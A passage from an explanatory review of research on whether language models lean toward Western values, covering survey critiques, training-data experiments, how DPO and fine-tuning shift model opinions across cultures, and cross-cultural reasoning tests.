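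The method somewhat overstates the noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for repeated prompts, 0.4 for rewordings and 0.6 between models. Adding the first two gives 0.7, which is 1.17 times the standard deviation between models. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is only 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), which is 0.83 times the standard deviation between models.

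More importantly, the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with the distance between models and countries. If every model gave nearly the same answers, all close to Sweden's, the differences between models would be so small that a little noise could raise the ratio above 1, but the answers would all still be far from Jordan's. So the criticism is strong against claims such as "Claude is more Western than GPT-4o", but much weaker against the claim that these models are generally on the self-expression side. The friendly and combative tones tended to move the models further toward self-expression.

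Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations, a problem that would remain even if the answers were stable. Models also decline to answer many of the questions that best separate societies. Llama 3.1 refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map.

### Whether AceGPT refutes the training-text explanation

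Nguyen and Ahmad also argue that if the Western lean came from the training text, training AceGPT on Arabic should have moved it towards Arab values, but it did not. They conclude that the lean may come more from the use of a short English survey than from the training data.

This evidence is very thin. AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so it has no position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad illustrated where it might fall by filling in the missing answer with the middle of the scale. This put AceGPT at about 0.5 for self-expression and 1.5 for secular values, near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They say this is not a valid measurement. The estimate puts AceGPT further from the self-expression end than any of the other ten models. If it were accurate, it would suggest that Arabic training had moved AceGPT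 away from the West, but not towards the Arab world.

AceGPT is a version of Llama 2 with further training on Arabic, as Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Having Beer after Prayer?*. Llama 2 was not among the 12 models, so we can't tell how much the Arabic training changed AceGPT's answers. Nearly 90% of Llama 2's own training data was English, so AceGPT's results can show at most whether some later Arabic training can undo the effects of mostly English pretraining. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked it every question in English.

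The Chinese models are also weak counterexamples. Nguyen and Ahmad describe Qwen2.5 as trained heavily on Chinese, but Takase and Honda estimated that the training data for its successor, Qwen 3, was 73% English and 23% Chinese. If English text causes a Western lean, a model trained on that mix should have one.

The criticism therefore makes the map less reliable for ranking individual models, but leaves the explanation for the general lean untested. A more basic limitation of all these surveys is that they mostly test finished chatbots, so any lean could come from pretraining or from later tuning.

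### What happens when the training text changes

The most direct test of whether models absorb opinions from text would be to train two models that differ only in their training text and give both the same survey. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest so far. It used 40 small models with 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and others on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. In the strictest comparison, an English-only model and a bilingual one were each trained on about 50 million tokens of English, taken from different documents, and the bilingual model was also trained on about 50 million tokens of its other language.

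Mukherjee and colleagues examined how models represent 1,000 English concepts internally, as long lists of numbers, rather than the opinions in their answers. For pairs of opposites such as red and white, they measured where each concept falls on the line between the two. A model that had also learned Chinese, for example, might place "wedding dress" nearer to red than an English-only model would. Each model's coordinates are arbitrary, so the researchers first used 3,000 other common words to rotate one model's coordinates into line with the other's.

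In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting numbers differed from each other, although some of the differences were quite uncertain. The direction of the change could depend on the second language, so adding Chinese might move a concept towards one end of a contrast and adding French might move it towards the other.

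This is good evidence that the languages in the training data affect how a model organises ideas in English, but it falls far short of showing that English gives models Western opinions. The changes could come from ordinary differences in what words mean and which words appear together. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether these changes affect what a model writes. The models were also small and trained on very little text, so they may not behave like commercial ones.

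Models trained only on Arabic offer another test, because they shouldn't lean Western if English text is the only source of that lean. Naous and colleagues collected Arabic tweets with a clear Arab setting, removed a name, dish, drink, place or similar item from each, and checked which items a model rated as likely to fill the gap. They compared many pairs of one Arab and one Western item and counted how often the model rated the Western one as more likely. A model that accounted for the setting would almost never do so.

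The tested models preferred the Western item in roughly 40 to 65% of the pairs. For a sentence about going for a drink after Islamic prayer, models suggested alcohol. The Arabic-only models also often preferred the Western item, though most of the multilingual models did so more often.

Naous and colleagues traced part of the problem to the subjects Arabic text covers. They built simple word-prediction models from six Arabic corpora and ran the same test on them. Arabic Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality training text, produced the strongest preference for Western items because so many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news and general web pages came next, and local news and tweets produced the weakest preference. Replacing English text with Arabic text therefore won't necessarily remove a Western lean, and developers who want to reduce it also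 have to consider what the text discusses and who wrote it.

But some of what looks like a cultural preference is difficulty with words. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, translated the test into English and found that models usually adapted to Arab settings better in English than in Arabic. An important reason is that many names of Arab people and dishes are also ordinary Arabic words. For instance, the dish name *makloube* also means "flipped", while *lasagna* written in Arabic letters has no other meaning.

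The effect was large for places. When Naous and Xu asked Llama 3.3 to pick out the place name in an Arabic text, it succeeded 80.7% of the time for Arab places and 95.6% for Western ones. In English, the figures were 98.6% for Arab places and 99.9% for Western ones. Many of the errors involved very common words, so adding more Arabic text might not help. A model that misses an Arab town because its name is also an adjective serves Arabic speakers worse, but that mistake isn't a Western opinion.

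Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round of the World Values Survey better than the two before it, another sign that models reflect their data. The models may have picked up these newer opinions from recent web pages or from the people who rated answers during tuning, but the comparison can't distinguish the two.

### Knowing where a user comes from

Even a model that knows a society's customs may not use them when it should. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, since each country has standard ones. They wrote conversations with users from ten countries and included clues to each user's country, such as a phone number in the French format or the name of a French shop. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature it showed. A French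 user should get an answer in Celsius and an American user one in Fahrenheit.

With one clue, the best model from each developer could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and with more clues it was almost always right. The models were much worse at choosing the right units. Without clues they chose correctly in 30 to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and adding clues improved this only slowly. The gap mostly disappeared when Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, although smaller models still struggled.

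The defaults were not consistently American. Most models declined to guess the user's country without clues, and those that did guess chose the United States most often. But the same models usually answered in metric units, which few Americans use.

These findings suggest that models also give some Western answers because they don't connect a local convention they have learned with the user. Telling a model to make that connection works well for units because nearly everyone in a country uses the same ones. It is riskier for values. If a model infers that a woman lives in Dodoma, it can safely give her distances in kilometres, but it may well be wrong if it assumes she shares the average Tanzanian's view of her duties to her uncle.

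## What preference tuning does to a model's cultural outlook and style

Surveys of finished chatbots can't test claim D, that tuning on English preference data makes a model's opinions, and perhaps its reasoning, more Western. The claim's plausibility depends partly on what preference tuning rewards, which a short formula specifies for direct preference optimization (DPO).

### What DPO rewards

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write out DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one rated pair of answers to the same prompt, it is

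loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

- w is the answer the rater chose (the winner) and l is the one the rater rejected (the loser).
- π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to each answer as a reply to the prompt.
- π_ref(w) and π_ref(l) are the same probabilities according to the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning.
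- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the reference model to reach the same loss.

Suppose β is 0.1, a common choice, and tuning has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and lowered the rejected answer's by 1. The chosen answer is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a third as likely. The difference in the square brackets is 2 − (−1) = 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −log(0.574), or about 0.55. Before tuning, the difference was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

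The loss would be the same if both answers had become more likely, the chosen one by 5 nats and the rejected one by 2, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The probability of an English answer is the probability that the model replies in English, multiplied by the probability of that particular answer given that it does. If both answers are in English, the first factor is the same for both and cancels out. So DPO on English pairs doesn't reward a model for writing English, though its use of English may still change as a side effect.

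The same goes for anything else the two answers share. Suppose both tell the woman in Dodoma to keep her savings and set boundaries with her uncle, and the rater picks the politer one. Training then rewards politeness, not the advice about boundaries. It rewards the advice only if the rejected answer said something different, such as that she should pay the fees, and if raters usually prefer the advice about boundaries. In reasoning-style tuning, the developer deliberately makes the two answers differ in reasoning style.

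Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, because its loss is just the negative log-probability of the example answer. The loss falls whenever the model becomes more likely to do something the examples do, such as write in English or assume that the user celebrates Thanksgiving.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is somewhere in between. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers, so features that both answers share cancel there too. But the reward model then scores whatever the language model writes, including kinds of answers that raters never compared, and the pairs don't determine how it should score those.

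Tuning could change a model's opinions, knowledge or tone, and researchers measure these in different ways. Telling the woman to pay expresses an opinion, understanding that *baba mdogo* means her father's younger brother takes knowledge, and answering warmly or in bullet points is a matter of tone.

### Comparing models before and after each stage

Ryan and colleagues were the first to track such changes across training stages for users around the world. They tested nine models: two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral, both with about 7 billion parameters), three models after supervised fine-tuning, and four after preference tuning. The preference ratings came from people for Llama 2 Chat and from GPT-4 for the other three preference-tuned models (Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr).

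The first test compared varieties of English. In a word game, one player gives clues and the other guesses a secret word. The models read transcripts of games between American, Indian or Nigerian players, cut off just before the right guess, and had to name the word. The base models named it correctly only about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, and accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the groups of players. After tuning, that gap reached up to 17.1 points.

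Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, one version of Mistral gained 29.3 points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Preference tuning changed much less. It significantly improved Zephyr's results on American transcripts, while Starling's changes were not significant.

Everyone gained, but Americans gained the most. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the difference, because a model that gets only 8% right can't show a large gap. The base models may already have understood American English better without being able to play the game.

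Ryan and colleagues then tested nine languages, from Arabic to Telugu, on two sets of questions about short passages. On the multiple-choice set, most languages improved significantly and none got significantly worse. On the other set, where the model has to find the answer in the passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four finished models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

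They attribute the difference to non-English text that was accidentally included in Tülu's fine-tuning data and makes up 13.1% of it. Starling's data come partly from the same sources, whereas Zephyr's are almost all English. The Bengali result is also consistent with this explanation, since Tülu's data include only 71 Bengali examples. The explanation is plausible, but they used models released by others and couldn't test it by retraining Tülu without the non-English text.

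To compare opinions, they used 245 survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected and that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, then subtracted another country's similarity score from the United States' score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries.

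| Compared with | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed similarly. Before tuning, all of them agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they agreed more with Americans. Their similarity to Germany, Australia and Brazil didn't change significantly relative to the United States, so the models moved towards a group of countries and not just towards America.

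This result compares base models with finished ones, which have been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning, so it doesn't prove that preference tuning makes models more American, though people often cite it that way. Nobody outside Meta could separate the effects of the two stages for Llama 2 Chat, because Meta never released the intermediate model. The shifts are also only a few points, and some of the change may come from the base models not having been trained to answer questions.

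Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling's reward model. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer to see how the model ranked them. For the roughly 20 countries that American pollsters had asked about, its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions (a rank correlation of 0.926 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.849 with a 2023 one). In the full ranking, the United States came second, behind Morocco, and North Korea, Turkmenistan and the Central African Republic were near the bottom.

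Yet Starling, the language model tuned with this reward model, did not adopt its ranking. Starling ranked the countries much as the other Mistral-based models did, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the tuning prompts rarely touched on opinions about countries, so the reward model's preferences about them did not affect Starling. Bias in a reward model may therefore do little harm on subjects that tuning doesn't cover, and it is not by itself evidence of bias in the finished model.

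### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Bhatia and colleagues trained their own models, which let them test each stage separately. They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

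Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and their makers weren't trying to teach a view on immigration.

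The researchers then applied preference tuning with two widely used English datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. They conclude that this stage changes a model's values little or not at all, but some of their results show larger changes. With UltraFeedback, DPO reduced the share of neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on three topics, and SimPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27, not far from the 0.38 that WildChat produced. Preference tuning did less than supervised fine-tuning, but "rarely realigns" would be a better summary than "minimal to no" change.

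The researchers attribute the small effect to the loss, which trains the model on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. In the two datasets, these answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. To test this explanation, they made 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 0.53. When they swapped the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's position in either direction, probably because it penalised the model for moving away from the fine-tuned version.

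So DPO can change a model's opinions a lot if the two answers in each pair differ in opinion, but in ordinary preference data they mostly don't. Ordinary data do contain some pairs that differ in values, mixed in with many that don't. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer clearly showed more of a given value. They looked for 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models and found 4,000 suitable pairs for each of 49 of them. DPO on those pairs consistently moved models towards the chosen value.

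### How a majority becomes a near-consensus

Small disagreements among raters can have a large effect because DPO pushes the model from a modest majority toward near-unanimity. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons. The average loss is lowest when σ(β × difference) equals 0.6, where the difference is how much tuning has raised the log-odds of A over B. With β at 0.1, this requires a difference of log(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.05 nats, which makes the odds of A over B 58 times what they were in the reference model. If the two answers were equally likely under the reference model, the tuned model would choose A over B 98% of the time. Training usually stops before the preference becomes this strong.

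Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same optimum. Durmus and colleagues surveyed a model that gave a probability of only 1.35% to an answer that two in five Americans had chosen. The shared optimum may help explain this result, though they didn't test that explanation.

The formula also means that if raters are split 50–50, the best difference is zero, so the model keeps whatever leaning the reference model had.

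In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in experiments on American opinions. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three base models with several combinations of methods. On questions covered in training, every combination exaggerated the imbalance in the data. This happened with supervised fine-tuning as well as with DPO, so DPO's formula can't be the whole explanation. The exaggeration mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering, although they still learned to favour the larger group.

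They also tried to remove a model's existing leaning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought even strongly partisan models back to the middle. DPO on balanced data changed their leaning little, and removing an extreme leaning this way required data in which a clear majority of answers came from the other side.

If the same holds for countries, recruiting equal numbers of American and Jordanian raters for the last stage won't neutralise a model that already leans towards American answers. Developers would need more Jordanians than Americans, or a more balanced set of examples at the fine-tuning stage. A lean could also spread through fine-tuning sets, many of which consist of answers from other chatbots. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that smaller models trained on a partisan model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up its leanings, even though none of the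 tasks explicitly asked for an opinion.

### Whether opinions tuned in English reach other languages

Tuning a chatbot on English pairs could also change the opinions it gives people who use it in Italian. Both responses in each pair are in English, so the language cancels out in the loss, and nothing in the training limits the change to English.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, compared models' political opinions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. They kept only the six of 15 models whose answers were reasonably consistent across different wordings. These models gave similar, mostly left-leaning answers in all five languages, with a few exceptions, such as somewhat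 stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

Similar answers across languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all languages, or separate sets that happen to agree. To tell these apart, the researchers tuned two of the models, Phi-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on pairs of answers to statements from English-language party manifestos. In each pair, one answer agreed with the statement and the other disagreed. To make a model left-leaning, they marked the answer a left-wing party would give as the preferred one. To make it right-leaning, they marked the other answer.

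The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After tuning, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. Llama showed a few small differences, but only one was significant, on the welfare state after right-wing tuning. The models shifted further when tuned to the right because they had started on the left. The short opinionated texts they wrote on request also shifted, but even those from the models tuned to the right mostly stayed left-leaning.

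This is the most direct evidence that English-only preference data can change what speakers of other languages get from a model. But the responses in each pair differed politically by design, so the experiment doesn't show what ordinary English data does. The five languages are also closely related, and all have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less text to follow English at least as closely, but they didn't test any. They also note that Choenni and colleagues found, by contrast, that the effects of fine-tuning on cultural values varied among twelve languages.

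### Giving raters something to disagree about

If models learn few values from ordinary preference data because the paired answers are too similar, they should learn more when the answers vary more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* while building the Community Alignment dataset.

The researchers first showed that people disagree far more than models do. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. The answers varied along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. Within each country, people's choices covered the whole range. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. Nearly all the models' answers in English were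 secular and emphasised self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This is a problem when collecting preferences, because developers usually get the answers for raters to compare by running a model several times on the same prompt. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one traditional answer. If all four answers recommend setting boundaries, a rater in Dodoma who thinks that family comes first can't express that view and can only choose between them on other grounds, such as how kindly they are worded.

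As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included an answer emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%.

To see whether this affects what a model learns, they took prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values, and made three versions of the dataset, with answers from one model run repeatedly, from 21 different models, or from one model asked for varied answers. In every version, GPT-4o picked the answer that better fitted a given value, such as traditional values. They then tuned two Llama models with DPO and other methods, and GPT-4o judged whether the tuned or the original model's answers fitted that value better.

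The tuned models won only slightly more often than chance when the answers came from repeated runs, or even from 21 models, but about 70 to 90% of the time with the varied answers. The rater and the methods were the same, so the difference must come from the answers the rater had to choose from. This strongly supports the explanation in *Value Drifts*, although GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, and it agreed with human labels only 78 to 86% of the time.

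Community Alignment applies the same method with human raters. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues count only 115 raters for HH-RLHF. They ran their tuning experiments on the PRISM prompts and did not report how tuning on Community Alignment changes models.

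These results suggest that ordinary English preference data is more a missed chance to correct an existing Western lean than a strong push towards the West. A model that already gives secular, individualist answers produces pairs in which both answers are secular and individualist, so preference tuning leaves that outlook roughly unchanged.

### Preferences from other cultures

Other researchers have changed who chooses the preferred answers. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated nine models' answers to questions about their own and other cultures. The dataset has 3,490 questions, covering local foods, manners, proverbs and everyday habits, and 31,700 rated answers. For DPO, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one. They compared the resulting models with models tuned by DPO on general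 preference data translated from English, such as UltraFeedback. GPT-4o then scored answers to 150 new questions per culture from 1 to 10, and its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93).

| Test | Model | Before tuning | Tuned on UltraFeedback | Tuned on CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Arabic | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
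| Chinese | Gemma 2 (9B) | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Chinese | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Chinese | Mistral (7B) | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

In Chinese, CARE helped every model more than UltraFeedback did, which supports the idea that culture-specific preferences add to what general preferences provide. The Arabic results are less convincing. UltraFeedback contains no judgements by Arabs about Arab culture, yet it raised the scores of Gemma and Llama about as much as CARE did. With Qwen2.5 and Mistral, UltraFeedback's gains were about half of CARE's or less. Some of the improvement in Arabic, at least for Gemma and Llama, may therefore come from better answers in general.

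Guo and colleagues also conclude that tuning helps models that already know a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral fits this, with almost no improvement in Chinese or Japanese. Llama doesn't fit so well, because it started nearly as low as Mistral in Chinese and had the largest gain of any model. The Japanese experiments are better evidence. Tuning on CARE raised Llama's score from 2.63 to 3.11. Swallow, a version of Llama with further pretraining and fine-tuning in Japanese, scored 5.69 before tuning on CARE and 6.01 after. The further training in Japanese therefore added about three points, compared with less than half a point from tuning on Japanese raters' preferences.

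The opinions category in CARE covers subjective questions about things like local traditions, not the political and moral questions in international surveys. CARE therefore measures mostly knowledge and whether an answer seems appropriate to local people. A model could score higher on it without its answers to the World Values Survey moving closer to those of Chinese or Arab respondents.

*CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is more clearly about knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained models with supervised fine-tuning on corrections of the models' own mistakes about various cultures, translated into the relevant languages, and then with DPO. They scored answers by how many facts matched a reference answer. Llama 3.1's score rose from 64.5 to 72.9 with both stages, and to just under 71 with either stage alone. So for facts, unlike for opinions in *Value Drifts*, the two stages seem to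 help about equally. That makes sense given the DPO loss, since they chose pairs in which one answer clearly had more facts right.

The ArabPref dataset shows that preference data written in English needn't express American preferences. For *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Arabic, about behaviour in 22 Arab countries. Each pair contrasts what people in a country prefer with what they discourage. The preferences differ within the Arab world. Holding hands in public, for instance, is acceptable in Lebanon but not in Egypt.

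After DPO on these pairs, scores for cultural appropriateness in English rose from 3.23 to 3.78 on a five-point scale for Llama 3.1, and from 3.41 to 4.33 for Jais, a model adapted to Arabic. But scores for general quality rose slightly more, from 3.35 to 3.96 for Llama 3.1 and from 3.58 to 4.59 for Jais. The AI judge may not have reliably distinguished cultural appropriateness from general quality, or tuning may have improved both. Either way, the cultural score alone can't show that the models learned Arab norms.

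Another approach is to give each country its own reward model. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used English conversations from PRISM with people from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. They started with a general reward model and found the pairs of responses on which people from each country disagreed with it. In training, they gave less weight to the strongest disagreements because they expected these were more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

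OpenAssistant's general model correctly predicted which of two answers people from a country preferred in 58.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training on the country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method raised it to 63.4%. With a more recent reward model, Tülu 3, the figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and 63.0%, so the new method made almost no difference. Training only on the disagreements, without the weighting, was worse than guessing, at 46.9% for the OpenAssistant model.

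On survey questions, the new method raised the similarity to people's answers by about nine points for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but slightly lowered it for Australia. The method also gives less weight to strong disagreements with the general model, though such a disagreement could be either one rater's slip or the most distinctively Chilean preference in the data.

Oh and colleagues tested reward models but didn't use them to tune a language model. A reward model that predicts Mexicans' preferences well may not produce a chatbot that Mexicans prefer, since Starling didn't end up with its reward model's view of countries.

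### Tone and variety

Preference tuning on ordinary data probably affects tone most clearly, because most of the pairs differ in tone. If raters keep choosing longer, more cautious or more cheerful answers, the model learns to write them whatever the subject. National preferences may also be partly about tone. Oh and colleagues looked at examples of pairs that their method weighted heavily, and found that the answers often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation rather than in the facts.

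Supervised fine-tuning again seems to cause most of the loss of variety in models' answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked, across training stages, how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations when it writes stories. Supervised fine-tuning caused the biggest drop. In one set of models, DPO then lowered the measure from 2.35 to 2.17, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 2.19. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found that models' answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning.

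A narrower range of answers leaves less room for unusual preferences of any kind, but that range isn't necessarily Western. An American reader might find the standard chatbot tone friendly and a Japanese reader might find it too familiar, or both might find it tiresome. To find out, researchers would need readers in several countries to rate the tone of a model's answers before and after each training stage, with the advice and facts kept the same.

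## Whether models show Western and East Asian styles of reasoning

Opinion surveys compare a model's answers with people's. Claim C, that models reason in a Western style, is about how models reach their answers. To test it, researchers must first specify what Western reasoners do differently.

Most researchers use the definitions of analytic and holistic thinking from *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001). Analytic thinkers detach an object from its context, categorize it by its attributes, and use rules about the category to predict its behavior. They rely on formal logic and avoid contradictions. Holistic thinkers look at the whole context and explain events by the relations within it. They rely more on experience than on abstract logic, expect things to change, and look for a middle way between opposing claims. Nisbett and colleagues found Westerners more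 analytic and East Asians more holistic, and they saw the same contrast between ancient Greece and China. Aristotle, for example, thought a stone falls because the stone itself has a property called gravity, while the Chinese explained events by a field of forces.

If claim C is true, a model trained mostly on English should group things by category, explain people's behaviour by their personalities, accept a valid argument even when its conclusion is implausible, and expect things to stay as they are. Most studies instead test whether a model does these things more when prompted in English than in Chinese or Japanese. This is a different question, because changing the language of a prompt doesn't change the training data.

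### Panda, monkey, banana

Psychologists measure a person's reasoning style with *triads*, sets of three items from which the person picks the two that belong together. Given a panda, a monkey and a banana, someone who picks the panda and the monkey because both are animals is grouping by category, while someone who picks the monkey and the banana because monkeys eat bananas is grouping by relation. Psychologists count the person's relational choices over many triads.

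Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave sets of three words to European Americans and to Chinese people who also spoke English. The Chinese participants grouped words by relationship more often than the Americans did, whichever language the test was in. People from mainland China and Taiwan, where pupils typically start English after elementary school, did so more often in Chinese than in English. People from Hong Kong and Singapore, where children start in kindergarten, chose the same way in both languages. A person's culture and the language of the test can therefore have separate effects.

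Psychologists disagree about how well the contrast describes people. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, a replication of three well-known findings, describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with many small samples and few replications. *Cognitive diversity in context* gives the contrast more support, having tested 240 children from the United States and China and found differences on three of four tasks. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* notes that the research on grouping relies heavily on Chinese participants and that nobody has repeated it in collectivist cultures outside Asia. Even if the contrast holds for Americans and Chinese people, it can't be assumed to describe how people reason elsewhere, such as in Tanzania.

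Triads have a further problem when the subject is a language model. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that a model has to learn relations like the one between monkeys and bananas, because such words often occur together and learning this helps it predict the next word. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) reports that models that learn meaning from word co-occurrence often fail to separate this kind of association from category membership. A model may therefore pair the monkey with the banana simply because of how it learned the words, in English as much as in Chinese.

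This may explain an early result. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times on ten triads mixed with ten filler questions. The models made relational choices 87% and 85% of the time, more than the average person in most Chinese provinces. This is surprising because they should have made few relational choices if heavily English training data made models analytic.

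Jin and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on holistic thinking, and both models scored above the human average of 4.87 on its seven-point scale. This is weaker evidence. GPT-4's score of 5.01 was above the human average by less than a third of the standard deviation among people. GPT-3.5 scored 5.35, but it may just have tended to agree with whatever statements it was given, since it also scored well above average on two other scales, one for seeing oneself as independent of other people and one for seeing oneself as connected to them.

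### Style, preference and imitation

Suppose a model reads about an employee who keeps arriving late. Asked in English, it blames carelessness, and asked in Chinese, it blames the working conditions. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Reasoning style:** the model gives more weight to the circumstances when it works in Chinese. If the story also mentioned a train strike, its judgement would change more in Chinese than in English.
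- **Preference among answers:** it favours "the situation" as an answer in Chinese, whatever the story says about the situation.
- **Imitation of writing:** it reaches the same judgement in both languages but mentions the circumstances first in Chinese, because Chinese texts of that kind usually do.

Only the first would support claim C. Most of the tests borrowed from psychology end in a rating or a choice, so they measure preference directly, but researchers can only infer reasoning style from the results.

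### Lu, Song and Zhang

The best-known study of this question is Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological measures in English and Chinese. Each model answered each measure 100 times in each language, starting afresh each time.

Four of the seven tasks were about *social orientation*, or whether someone puts personal goals or the group first. In one, the model picked a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues, and more overlap meant a closer connection. Both models chose more overlap in Chinese. The other three tasks measured what Lu and colleagues call cognitive style. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes them:

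- The models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it. They blamed circumstances more in Chinese and personality more in English.
- The models judged arguments that were valid but had absurd conclusions. One argued that all things made of plants are healthy, that cigarettes are made of plants, and that cigarettes are therefore healthy. The models rejected such arguments more often in Chinese.
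- The models estimated the chance of a change, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. They gave higher probabilities in Chinese.

Answers in Chinese were also more likely to say that the matter depended on the situation, or to give a range instead of a single score. When asked to recommend a slogan for an insurance company, GPT was more likely in Chinese to choose one about the customer's family over one about the customer's own peace of mind.

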